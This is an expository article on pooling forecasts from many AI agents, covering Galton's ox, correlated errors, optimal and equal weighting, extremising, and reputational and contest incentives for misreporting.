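# Combining forecasts from many AI agents: anonymous pooling or identified contributors

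## Two ways of combining many forecasts

Forecast combination means merging several predictions of the same quantity or event into one. The aggregator is the person, rule or program that merges them. The US intelligence community and the Virginia Department of Health are among the organizations that have used forecasts from online crowds (Lehmann 2025, *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*).

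Anonymous aggregation combines forecasts without regard to who made them, most simply by taking their mean or median. Identified aggregation uses forecasts that can be linked to a lasting contributor and that contributor's past forecasts. The aggregator can then favour contributors with good records, and contributors can answer one another. Researchers have debated the two approaches for human forecasters for decades. The debate now extends to AI agents, which are language models set up with instructions and tools to act on their own. These agents also make forecasts, and one operator can run a great many of them.

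### Galton's ox

The usual starting point is a competition at the West of England Fat Stock and Poultry Exhibition in Plymouth, which the statistician Francis Galton described in *Nature* in March 1907. Visitors paid sixpence for a numbered card, on which they wrote their name, their address and a guess at what a fat ox would weigh after slaughter and dressing. The best guesses won prizes. Galton borrowed the cards, set aside 13 that were defective or illegible, and ranked the other 787. He reported a middle guess of 1,207 lb and a true weight of 1,198 lb.

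Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went back to Galton's papers and found that both figures were slightly off. The median guess was 1,208 lb and the ox weighed 1,197 lb, an error of 11 lb, or about 1%. The mean, which Galton published only after a reader asked about it, was 1,197 lb, the same as the ox's weight. The individual guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 lb.

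This result is easy to overstate. One entrant guessed the weight exactly and so matched the mean, and the ranks in Wallis imply that at least 40 others did as well as the median or better. *On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators* (2022) also points out that part of the median's success is arithmetic. Whichever side of the median the truth lies on, the median is closer to it than every guess on the other side, and those guesses make up half the crowd, so the median will almost always beat the typical guesser.

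Crowds beat their best guesser much less often. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) found that the crowd beat every one of its members in less than 2% of almost 10,000 forecast experiments, which were built from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's database of economic forecasts. However, Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast public events, reports that its combined forecast is often better than any individual forecaster. Both findings can be true. On a single question, somebody in a large group will usually be closer to the outcome than the average forecast, if only by luck. But it is rarely the same person over hundreds of questions, so a combined forecast that is never far off can finish near the top.

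### When a crowd is wise

James Surowiecki's 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds* names four conditions for a wise crowd. The crowd's members should have diverse information, judge independently, and be able to specialise and use local knowledge, and there should be some mechanism for combining their private judgements into a joint one.

The benefit of combining forecasts depends mostly on their independence. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019) explain in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* that averaging cancels errors if they are independent and of similar size. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, prove a precise version for the median. Suppose that people judge independently and are equally good, and that each is less than 50% likely to guess too low and less than 50% likely to guess too high. Then the probability that the median is right never falls as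 the group grows, and it approaches certainty.

Dietrich and List call these assumptions very unrealistic. People talk to each other, read the same evidence and work under the same conditions, so their judgements are influenced by common causes. A weaker theorem still holds when these causes are taken into account. If people tend to be competent but some situations mislead them all, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability usually levels off short of certainty. If the Plymouth ox had looked heavier than it was to butchers and farmers alike, collecting another thousand guesses would not have corrected the error.

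### Scoring a probability

Galton could measure his crowd's error in pounds, but forecasts of events are usually probabilities, and one dry day does not prove that "70% chance of rain" was wrong. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster who scores above 0.25 would have done better by always saying 50%.

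Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the score to discourage gaming. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters often found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather, and so forecast something other than what they expected. His formula removes that incentive. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%. If she reports 70%, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 90% to look decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she had reported 50%. A proper scoring rule is a reward formula that gives the best expected score to an honest report. It keeps forecasters honest only if they care about nothing but their expected score.

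(Published Brier scores do not all use the same scale. Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, which doubles every figure, and Wang and colleagues also use the doubled version.)

### Known or unknown, central or decentralised

People arguing about anonymous pooling often treat two separate questions as one. The first is whether anyone can tell who a contributor is. The second is whether a central aggregator combines the forecasts, or contributors choose what to add and when, so that the joint result emerges from their actions. Surowiecki's "decentralization" is a different concept, about where people get their knowledge. There is a familiar example of each of the four combinations of answers.

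| | A central aggregator combines the forecasts | Contributors build the result themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Identity plays no part | Anonymous poll | Market with anonymous traders |
| Identity plays a part | Poll weighted by past accuracy | Wiki, or market with named accounts |

A rule for combining forecasts can be anonymous even when the forecasters are named. Dietrich and List call a rule anonymous if its result stays the same when the judgements are shuffled among the people who made them. Galton's median is anonymous in this sense, even though every card carried a name and address. So is the Community Prediction on Metaculus, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Metaculus scores every user, but the formula does not use the scores.

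A poll can also weight forecasters by their track records. Metaculus used to run one alongside the median, the Metaculus Prediction, which calibrated and weighted each user, and deprecated it in November 2024. For questions that resolved in 2021, it had a Brier score of 0.107, against 0.108 for the Community Prediction, so calibration and weighting improved accuracy very little. On a small set of exchange-rate questions, Lehmann found that it did worse than a random walk, a much cruder model that starts from today's rate and assumes only that it will keep fluctuating as much as before. The average squared error was 0.0725 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.0421 for the random walk. Weighting has had better results elsewhere, notably in the geopolitical tournament reported in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), where it was one of several adjustments to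 the raw polls.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the forecast. Nobody assigns weights to the traders; a trader's influence depends on how much money he bets. Accurate traders tend to gain money and poor ones tend to lose it, so influence gradually shifts towards those who have been right, even if all the traders are anonymous.

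On a wiki, the page history shows which account made each edit, so an editor who doubts a change can look up what else that account has done before deciding whether to undo it. Similarly, traders in a market with named accounts can copy a trader with a good record or bet against someone with a bad one.

It helps to keep the two questions apart when reading the evidence, because if a market with named accounts beats an anonymous poll, the advantage could come from either the names or the market. *Crowd Prediction Systems*, a later study by Atanasov and co-authors, is unusual in measuring the effects of both the system's design and the forecasters' track records in one comparison.

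### Who sees the name

"Identified" is too imprecise, because a contributor may be known to one audience and hidden from another. The aggregator, the other contributors and the public can each use a contributor's name for different purposes.

An aggregator can use a forecaster's track record to set weights. This requires a stable label that links today's forecast to earlier ones, but not a real name, and enough earlier forecasts to judge by. Galton could not have weighted his entrants this way because the contest was a one-off. Track records are also slow to build, since a geopolitical question can take months or longer to resolve, as Wang and colleagues note. They used 14 sets of human forecasts to test a method that doesn't wait for outcomes. It scores each person against the other people's forecasts, then averages only the forecasters who score highest, roughly the top tenth. It was more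 accurate than four existing methods that also did without outcomes. But it relies on other people's forecasts being a fair guide to the truth, so if most of the group makes the same mistake, it could pick the people who share it.

Naming contributors changes whose opinions influence the others. Contributors can defer to someone with a strong record or press that person for reasons. They can also herd, following a respected name further than their own information justifies. Anonymous forecasts can influence people too. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens because the first few forecasts might otherwise bias later ones, which could happen even if nobody knew who made them.

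The public rewards forecasters, so what it sees affects their incentives. According to Lehmann, most forecasters on open platforms take part mainly to build a reputation rather than to earn money. In the tournament that supplied most of his questions, the average payout was under 10 dollars per forecaster, and only the most accurate could claim anything. A public record gives forecasters a reason to work hard, but it may also give them a reason to misreport their beliefs if a bold or safe number would look better.

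Anonymity removes that motive but leaves another, because some contributors want to influence the combined forecast. Suppose three people believe that the chance of an event is 20%, 30% and 70%. Their mean is 40%. If the third person thinks this is far too low and anonymously reports 100%, the mean rises to 50%. The median stays at 30% either way. Dietrich and List prove that, on a single question, nobody can pull the median towards their own view by misreporting, whereas anyone who disagrees with a mean can usually shift it.

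### What a name means for an AI agent

A person's name normally refers to one mind with one history, but what counts as one AI agent is less clear. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree. Agents range from a bare language model that receives a question and returns a probability to a system that searches the web, calls other programs, stores notes and revises its forecast over many steps. Such a system's forecast depends on how the whole system is set up as well as on the model.

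So "the same forecaster" could mean at least five things:

- the model, that is, the trained network that produces the text
- the particular version of it, since developers replace versions often
- the operator, the person or company that wrote the instructions and chose the tools
- the running copy, one session with its own memory and its own set of documents
- the account under which the forecast appears

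An account's track record can differ from that of the model behind it. If an operator swaps the model, the account keeps a history of forecasts that the new model didn't make. If the operator then opens a new account for the old model, that account starts with no history, even though the model has made many forecasts.

Two product names can also refer to the same underlying model, as Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says of those two products. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An aggregator that identified forecasters by product name would count them as two. An earlier version, Fable 5, had more than one model answering under a single name. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), when Fable 5 was released in June 2026, a different model, Claude Opus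 4.8, answered queries on some topics. The safeguards that caused this were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Still, an agent running on Fable 5 might have answered a question about elections with one model and a question about cyberattacks with another, and a single record would have covered both.

This can happen without bad faith, although an operator who wanted more say could open extra accounts on purpose. Platforms have to decide how much of this to track. By default, Metaculus excludes bots from its combined forecasts, so even its anonymous median depends on knowing whether a person is behind each account.

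Knowing which model an agent runs on probably helps to predict its mistakes, because copies of one model have learned from the same training. The rewards, however, go to the account or its operator, and an aggregator may know one identity without the other. The model matters to whether pooling AI forecasts still helps when many agents make the same errors, while the account or operator matters to whether it still helps when contributors, or the people running them, care about their standing. Names could help with shared errors, since an aggregator that knows twenty forecasts came from one model can avoid treating them as twenty separate opinions. But making those names public also gives contributors a reputation to protect.

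## What the mathematics says about shared errors and known contributors

The value of twenty forecasts from one model depends on their error correlation, which measures how much two forecasters err in the same direction on the same questions. A correlation of 0 means that one forecaster's error doesn't help predict the other's, while 1 means that their errors always rise and fall together.

### What averaging cannot remove

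Suppose N forecasters predict the same quantity. Each is right on average, each has error variance s² (the average squared error), and each pair has error correlation r. The error of their average forecast is the sum of their errors divided by N, so its variance is the variance of that sum divided by N². The variance of the sum contains s² once for each of the N forecasters and r·s² once for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by N² gives the error variance of the average:

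s²[1 + (N − 1)r] / N = r·s² + (1 − r)s² / N

The last term shrinks as the group grows, but r·s² stays the same, so averaging cannot bring the total below r·s².

The effective number of forecasters is the number of independent forecasters whose average forecast would be equally accurate. The average of N independent forecasts has an error variance of s²/N, so the effective number is N / [1 + (N − 1)r]. For any r above 0, it never exceeds 1/r. The table sets s² to 1.

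| Error correlation | 3 forecasters | 10 forecasters | 1,000 forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 | variance 0.33, effective number 3 | 0.10, effective number 10 | 0.001, effective number 1,000 |
| r = 0.2 | variance 0.47, effective number 2.1 | 0.28, effective number 3.6 | 0.20, effective number 5.0 |
| r = 0.7 | variance 0.80, effective number 1.3 | 0.73, effective number 1.4 | 0.70, effective number 1.4 |

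Three forecasters with a correlation of 0.2 beat a thousand with a correlation of 0.7.

Real forecasters are not equally good, and some pairs are more alike than others. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, prove that the formula still holds on average. Take every possible group of a given size from a panel and average their squared errors. The result follows the same formula, with s² as the panel's average error variance and r as its average covariance divided by s². (The covariance of two errors is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.)

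They applied this to the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Philadelphia Fed's quarterly poll of about 40 economists. The estimated r was 0.80 to 0.84 for economic growth and 0.58 to 0.65 for inflation. At the shortest horizon, averaging five economists' forecasts reduced the mean squared error to 84% of a single economist's for growth and 66% for inflation. Averaging fifteen reduced it to 82% and 61%. These figures are for typical groups, and some groups of five can do much better or worse.

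*On the efficacy of the wisdom of crowds to forecast economic indicators*, a different study of the same survey, supports the same conclusion. It puts the crowd's average error at about 20% and a randomly chosen economist's at 22%. Sandro Reia and José Fontanari, in *Wisdom of crowds*, also tried replacing the economists with simulated forecasters whose guesses had the same spread but scattered independently around the truth. The simulated crowd beat most of its members in 99.8% of 8,650 cases and the real one in only 66.8%, evidently because the real economists shared much of their error.

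Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when they share no mistake. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and two forecasters each report 50% plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so it always differs from the true probability by 0.5, which adds 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's error. The noise adds only 0.01. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96, although their misjudgements are unrelated. Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, split each error into an unpredictable shock common to all forecasters and the forecaster's own deviation from the best available forecast. Better aggregation can reduce only the second part. The common shock alone tends to make correlations measured against yes-or-no outcomes high, which matters when interpreting the figures for AI models.

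### Why more spread need not mean more accuracy

A well-known identity seems to offer a simple way of improving a crowd. Machine-learning researchers call it the Krogh–Vedelsby identity, and social scientists often call it Scott Page's diversity prediction theorem. For any set of forecasts combined by their mean,

group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread

where the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean. Take three people who put the chance of an event at 20%, 30% and 70%, and suppose it happens. Their squared errors are 0.64, 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.407. The spread is 0.047. The mean forecast is 40%, and its squared error is 0.36, exactly the difference.

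More spread does not always make the group more accurate. If the first person had said 0% instead of 20%, the spread would have risen from 0.047 to 0.082, but the average individual error would have risen more, from 0.407 to 0.527. The group's error would have worsened from 0.36 to 0.44. Reia and Fontanari make the general objection that nobody can change the spread while holding the individual errors fixed, so the identity alone is no reason to add diversity.

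They also examined forecasts of nominal GDP from the Philadelphia survey and found that the crowd's error was larger when the economists disagreed more. The rank correlation between the spread of their forecasts and the crowd's error was 0.31 for the current quarter, 0.25 for two quarters ahead and 0.14 for four quarters ahead. The identity also doesn't guarantee that the crowd beats most of its members. In one case, 85% of the 39 economists did better than the group's average forecast because four wild forecasts had distorted it.

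This evidence is a good reason to distrust a crowd that disagrees strongly on a particular question, but a weaker reason to avoid recruiting a more varied crowd. Hard questions probably produce both more disagreement and larger errors, and the same positive correlation between disagreement and error appeared among the simulated forecasters, who were independent by construction. By the variance formula, if every forecaster has error variance s², the expected spread is s²(1 − r)(N − 1)/N. Lowering the error correlation r while keeping s² fixed raises the spread and lowers the group's error by the same amount. So diversity helps if it reduces r without reducing individual accuracy too much. To weigh these effects, an aggregator needs to know something about the contributors.

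### Weights from the error covariance

John Bates and Clive Granger worked out in 1969 how to weight two forecasts to minimise the error of their combination. Newbold and Granger extended the method to larger groups in 1974, as Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) recount in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research.

The method starts from the error covariance matrix, Σ, a square table with each forecaster's error variance on the diagonal and the covariance of each pair's errors elsewhere. If w is the list of weights, the combined forecast has error variance w′Σw. The aggregator chooses the weights that minimise this variance and sum to 1, so that the combined forecast is right on average if the individual forecasts are.

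At the minimum, moving a little weight from one forecaster to another must make no difference. That can only be so if every forecaster's error has the same covariance with the combined error, since otherwise the aggregator could gain by moving weight towards whoever had the lowest. In symbols, Σw must be a list of identical numbers. Solving for w and scaling the weights to add up to 1 gives

w = Σ⁻¹1 / (1′Σ⁻¹1)

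where 1 stands for a column of ones. A forecaster earns weight by being accurate and by erring differently from the rest.

Elliott and Liao note that equal weights are optimal when every row of Σ has the same sum. This holds if all forecasters are equally accurate and all pairs are equally correlated. It can hold in other cases too, but usually not for a mixture of model families.

### Nine copies and an outsider

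Suppose nine AI agents run on one model. Each has an error variance of 1, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.8. A tenth agent runs on another developer's model. It is less accurate, with an error variance of 1.44, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.2 with those of each of the nine.

The nine agents' average has a variance of (1 + 8 × 0.8)/9, or 0.82. A tenth copy of the same model would barely change this. Adding the outsider with an equal weight lowers the variance to 0.72, even though it is the worst forecaster of the ten, because its covariance with each of the nine is only 0.2 × 1 × 1.2 = 0.24.

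To find the best weights, treat the nine as a single forecaster with variance 0.822. The outsider's weight is then

(0.822 − 0.24) / (0.822 + 1.44 − 2 × 0.24) = 0.33

and the variance falls to 0.63. The nine copies share the other two thirds, about 7.5% each.

| How the aggregator sets the weights | What it must know | Outsider's weight | Error variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | Nothing about the agents | 10% | 0.72 |
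| By accuracy alone (inverse of error variance) | Each agent's accuracy | 7% | 0.75 |
| Half to each model family | Each agent's family | 50% | 0.69 |
| Optimally | Accuracy and correlations | 33% | 0.63 |

Weighting by past accuracy alone does worse here than ignoring identity, because it takes weight away from the outsider, whose forecast is the only one that adds much. Splitting the weight equally between the families requires no track records and recovers about two fifths of the possible gain. Knowing which model underlies each forecast can therefore help more than knowing each contributor's past accuracy. But this depends on the numbers, and if the outsider's error variance were 4, giving it half the weight would be worse than weighting every forecast equally.

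An aggregator that cannot tell the agents apart cannot use any of these improvements. A weighted average that treats ten unlabelled forecasts alike must give each one a tenth of the weight.

### Negative weights

The formula sometimes gives a forecaster a weight below zero. For two forecasters with error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the noisier one (say the first) gets a negative weight when ρ exceeds σ₂/σ₁, as Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) explain in *Too similar to combine?*

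A negative weight can correct an error that two judges share. Suppose two judges of Galton's ox always err in the same direction, one by exactly twice as much as the other. The better judge says 1,203 lb and the worse one 1,209 lb. The 6 lb gap equals the better judge's error, so subtracting it from 1,203 gives the ox's true weight, 1,197 lb. This is the same as giving the better judge's estimate a weight of 2 and the worse judge's a weight of −1. Weights between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 would give an answer between 1,203 and 1,209 lb, and the ox's true weight is outside that range.

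The same thing can happen in larger groups. Radchenko and colleagues give an example with three forecasts whose variances are 1, 3 and 5 and whose correlations are all 0.9. The best weights are 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4.

The aggregator has to estimate ρ, and when two forecasters are very similar, a small error in the estimate can turn a large positive weight into a large negative one. The usual remedy is to set negative weights to zero. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) explains that forbidding negative weights has the same effect as lowering some of the estimated variances and covariances before applying the formula. If those estimates were too high by chance, the constraint partly corrects them. But zero is an arbitrary cut-off. In tests on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, Radchenko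 and colleagues used past data to choose the cut-off and improved on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and by up to 20% for GDP growth.

Another drawback of negative weights is that a forecaster who knows their weight is negative can raise the combined forecast by reporting a lower number.

### Why equal weights often win

Estimating the optimal combination is hard even without negative weights, because it depends on the correlations between agents' errors. Ten agents have 45 pairwise correlations, and a thousand have 499,500. Only resolved questions provide data for estimating them.

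Economists have repeatedly found that a plain average of forecasts predicts at least as well as one with elaborate weights. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues report that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series in the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 time series.

The most common explanation is that errors in estimating the weights reduce accuracy more than better weights improve it. *The forecast combination puzzle*, by Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, gives a theoretical version. The usual proof of optimality treats the weights as fixed numbers, but estimated weights vary with the sample. That variation increases the variance of the combined forecast and can also bias it.

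Elliott and Liao weigh the cost against the gain. With m forecasts and T resolved questions, the expected advantage of estimated weights over equal ones is, at best,

(V_equal − V_best) − V_best × (m − 1)/T

where V_equal and V_best are the error variances under equal and truly optimal weights. For the ten agents, the gain is 0.092 and the cost is 0.63 × 9/T, so estimated weights break even after about 62 resolved questions. If the aggregator knows which agents share a model and gives those agents equal weights, it has only one number to estimate, the outsider's share. The break-even point drops to about 7 questions. Both figures assume that accuracy and correlations stay constant, and an operator who replaces the model underneath an account breaks that assumption.

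For human economists, the gain from estimating weights is usually too small to be worth pursuing. Elliott and Liao took 6,648 groups of three economists from the Philadelphia survey who had all forecast GDP growth in at least 40 of the same quarters. On new data, simple averaging beat estimated weights in about half of the groups. They also generated random patterns of positive correlation among seven equally accurate forecasters. With 100 past outcomes to learn from, nearly all the potential gains were smaller than the accuracy lost by estimating the weights. With 200 outcomes, 90% were.

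*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists structural breaks as another explanation, because old weights stop being appropriate when the process being forecast changes. It also mentions forecasts so weak that the ideal weights are nearly equal anyway. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) questions whether equal weights win at all. It argues that when two combinations use the same underlying models, uncertainty about those models can obscure the effect of the weights, which makes it hard to tell the combinations apart with standard tests. On this view, many of the comparisons are closer to draws than to wins for equal weights.

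These results don't make equal weights safe for AI agents. Elliott and Liao also worked out when a plain average does worst compared with the best weights, assuming equally accurate forecasters with no negative correlations. This happens when some forecasters have independent errors and the rest are near-copies, which Elliott and Liao call "padding". The best response is to drop the padding and average the others. If 160 of 200 forecasters are padding, the plain average's expected squared error can be nearly 60% higher than necessary. Elliott and Liao consider this unlikely among economists, and add that one might ignore forecasts that are almost identical. But an operator can create 160 copies of an AI agent very cheaply, and an aggregator that doesn't know where forecasts come from may find the copies hard to recognise if each adds a little noise.

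Their simulations suggest a compromise of searching past data for the best subset of forecasters, then averaging their forecasts with equal weights. With two independent forecasters, six near-copies and 100 past outcomes, the plain average had a squared error of 1.74, compared with 1.61 for fully estimated weights and 1.53 for the subset method. The lowest attainable error was 1.50. With seven independent forecasters and one redundant one, the plain average had the lowest error of the three methods, at 1.16, compared with 1.21 for the subset method and 1.23 for estimated weights.

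The older evidence favours ignoring correlations altogether. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues report that weights based only on past accuracy have generally done better than weights that also tried to use correlations, because correlations are so hard to estimate. That advice suits a panel in which all the pairs are about equally correlated. It fails in the ten-agent example, where the correlations differ greatly between pairs. Names help there because they tell the aggregator where to expect the high correlations before it has any data. (How well learned weights work for actual AI forecasts is a separate, empirical matter.)

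### When to push a pooled probability away from the middle

The analysis so far assumes that forecasters differ because of error. They may also differ because they know different things, and then even a well-weighted average of their forecasts may not be extreme enough.

Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and three forecasters each find one piece of evidence that justifies raising the probability to 70%. If they all found the same piece, the combined forecast should be 70%. If they found three independent pieces, it should be about 93%, because each piece multiplies the odds (the probability of yes divided by the probability of no) by 7/3, and together they multiply them by 12.7. All three forecasters report 70% in both cases, so an aggregator with only those numbers cannot determine whether to answer 70% or 93%.

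Extremising means moving a pooled probability further from 50% than the average forecast. Log-odds pooling is a convenient way to do this. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) give the formula in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, where they learn the weights for language models. The aggregator converts each probability p to its log-odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and converts the total back to a probability. If the weights add up to 1, three forecasts of 70% produce 70%. If every weight is 1, they produce 93%. If the evidence behind the three forecasts partly overlaps, the weights should add up to between 1 and 3.

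The limits of the probability scale, as well as shared information, are a reason to extremise, a point Peng and colleagues credit to Baron and co-authors (2014). Someone who ought to say 97% can err by at most 3 points upwards but by up to 97 downwards, so noisy forecasts of near-certain events average out too close to 50%.

Moving the combined forecast away from 50% is also right only if everyone started at 50%. Suppose the event has a base rate of 5%, and three forecasters with independent evidence each say 20%. Each piece of evidence has multiplied the odds by 4.75, and together they raise the probability to about 85%. Adding the forecasts' log-odds with a weight of 1 each, without allowing for the base rate, would give 1.5%.

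*Partial Information Framework* (Satopää, Jensen and colleagues, 2015) builds a general model on this idea. Each forecaster is calibrated (when she says 70%, the event happens 70% of the time) but uses only part of the available information. The more information a forecaster uses, the more her forecasts vary from question to question, whereas the usual case for averaging treats forecasters as noisy instruments and high variability as a bad sign. The covariance between two people's forecasts measures how much their information overlaps. When calibrated forecasts differ, no weighted average of two or more of them, including the simple average, is the best way to combine them.

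Satopää and colleagues tested the model on probability forecasts of geopolitical events and on 416 students' guesses at the weights of 20 people in photographs. In both cases, the model was more accurate than methods that treat disagreement as noise. It can be used without any known outcomes, but measuring the overlap between two forecasters requires knowing which forecasts each one made.

How to combine AI agents' forecasts depends on both which model each agent runs on and what it has read. Several runs of one model on the same documents are much like repeated readings from one instrument, so the aggregator should average them without extremising. If the runs searched different sources, their disagreements may contain real information, and some extremising could be justified. Extremising runs that share the same evidence can make the forecast overconfident. Suppose the true chance is 70%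 and three copies with the same evidence all forecast 70%. Extremising to 93% worsens the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.26, which is worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%.

### Majority votes

Shared errors have a similar effect on yes-or-no votes. Under the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty as the number of voters grows, provided that they judge independently and each is more than 50% likely to be right. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%.

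Now suppose that on a random half of the questions, all the voters repeat one shared opinion, which is also right 60% of the time. Each voter is as accurate as before, but the majority vote of even a very large group is now right only about 80% of the time. It is right on 60% of the questions with a shared opinion and on nearly all of the rest.

Correlation can also make a large group worse than one of its members. Suppose each voter is 80% likely to be right on half of the questions and 40% likely on the other half, where the obvious evidence is misleading. A single voter is right 60% of the time. The majority vote of a very large group is almost always right on the first half and almost always wrong on the second, so it is right only about 50% of the time. The weaker theorem mentioned earlier, in which larger groups remain more reliable even though some situations mislead everyone, does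 not apply here because it assumes that voters tend to be competent. A thousand copies of one AI model would have the same problem if the model were slightly worse than chance on many of the questions.

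## What theory says about forecasters who are judged by name

The formulas for combining forecasts assume that people report what they believe. A forecaster whose name is on the report may do better by reporting something else. In economists' models of professional forecasters, the reward determines whether forecasts shift towards what everyone already expects or away from it.

In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) derive both effects from the same starting point. Everyone shares a public expectation, say that the economy will grow by 2%. Each forecaster also has a private estimate, which equals the truth plus an independent error. An honest forecaster reports an average of the two, weighted by how reliable each one is. If her private estimate is 4% and she trusts it as much as the public expectation, she reports 3%.

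### Wanting to look well informed

Suppose that clients pay more for forecasters who seem to have good private information. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this reputational cheap talk. Talk is "cheap" when it carries no direct cost or reward and matters only through what listeners infer from it. If the clients believe that the forecaster is honest, she has a reason not to be:

1. The clients hear 3%, know that the public expectation was 2%, and work out that her private estimate was 4%.
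2. When the growth figure comes out, they will compare it with 4%. The closer it is, the better informed she will seem.
3. She herself expects growth of about 3%, so she expects her private estimate to look a point too high. She would rather they thought it was 3%.
4. An honest forecaster with a private estimate of 3% would report 2.5%, so she reports 2.5%.

If clients expect the shading and correct for it, she has a reason to shade again, so no rule that reveals her exact estimate is stable. A vaguer report can be stable. In one equilibrium, she says only whether her private estimate is above or below the public expectation, and clients interpret her report correctly. Her forecasts are then unbiased but contain less information than honest ones. In another equilibrium, she says the same thing whatever she knows, and everyone ignores her.

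A companion paper, *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006), covers yes-or-no events. An expert gets a private signal that points to yes or no, then announces one or the other. She reports her signal honestly only if the belief everyone shared beforehand is not too lopsided. If signals are right 65% of the time, that belief must put the chance of yes between 35% and 65%. At 70%, an expert whose signal says no still thinks yes is more likely (about 56%), so she says yes to improve her chance of looking right, and her announcement doesn't reveal her signal.

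These results assume that there is some public information for forecasters to shade their reports towards, and that a forecaster knows no more about her ability than the clients do. A forecaster who knows she is good has a reason to exaggerate, because able forecasters' honest reports differ more from the public expectation.

In this model, clients use everything they know to work out afterwards how good the forecaster's information was. If they instead commit in advance to judging her by the distance between her forecast and the outcome, she does best by reporting honestly. This is the most useful condition for platform designers, and it is a good argument for publishing the scoring formula before the forecasts come in.

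### Competing for first place

A fixed scoring formula stops encouraging honest forecasts if only the top scorer gets anything. Suppose eleven people forecast one event, the best score wins a prize, and tied winners share it equally, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2001 working paper on contests. Ten of them report the shared belief of 70%. If the eleventh also believes 70% and reports it, all eleven tie and she expects 1/11 of the prize, or about 9%. If she reports 71% instead, she wins the whole prize if the event happens, which has a 70% chance. Misreporting worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.2100 to 0.2101. Even reporting 69% would be better for her than honesty, since she would win with a 30% chance.

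The ten rivals can reason the same way, so they would not stay at 70%. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) solves a one-event contest between a forecaster who knows the true probability and one who knows nothing. Both end up reporting 0% or 100%.

In the growth example with very many contestants, each wants to be right when few others are. The others cluster around the public expectation of 2%, so a forecaster has a better chance of this by moving away from that figure. Ottaviani and Sørensen's formula gives the private estimate a weight of 0.62, compared with 0.5 in an honest forecast, and the forecaster reports 3.24%.

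The table applies their formulas to all the cases, taking every report at face value and assuming that the public expectation and the private estimates each have a standard error of one percentage point.

| Behaviour | Report when the private estimate is 4% | Mean squared error of one forecast | Mean squared error of a very large crowd's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 3% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Shading while clients believe her | 2.5% | 0.63 | 0.56 |
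| Reputational equilibrium | "Above 2%", worth 2.56% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Winner-take-all contest | 3.24% | 0.53 | 0.15 |

The contest makes each forecast slightly worse but the average much better. Every honest forecaster includes the public expectation in her report, so a plain average gives it too much weight. Exaggeration partly corrects this, much as extremising does. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021) note in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that Lichtendahl and co-authors proved a similar result in 2013. They add that better aggregation methods than the plain average can make good use of honest reports. An aggregator that knows the contest strategy can also undo the exaggeration exactly, but it could not recover a private estimate of 4% from a report of only "above".

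Monroe and colleagues show that forecasters in a contest may misreport their beliefs however many questions it includes, contrary to a common hope. Suppose one forecaster knows that each of 32 events has a 90% chance, and her rivals know nothing and say 50% every time. She is far ahead, and reporting 70% protects her lead. With one such rival, it cuts her chance of losing from about 0.08% to less than 0.001%, by direct calculation. The gain is tiny, but the contest gives her no reason to forgo it, so the organiser receives forecasts of 70% for events she knows are 90% likely. Weaker contestants have the opposite incentive and gamble on extreme reports. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be nearly honest if each has a real chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's reports and the outcomes.

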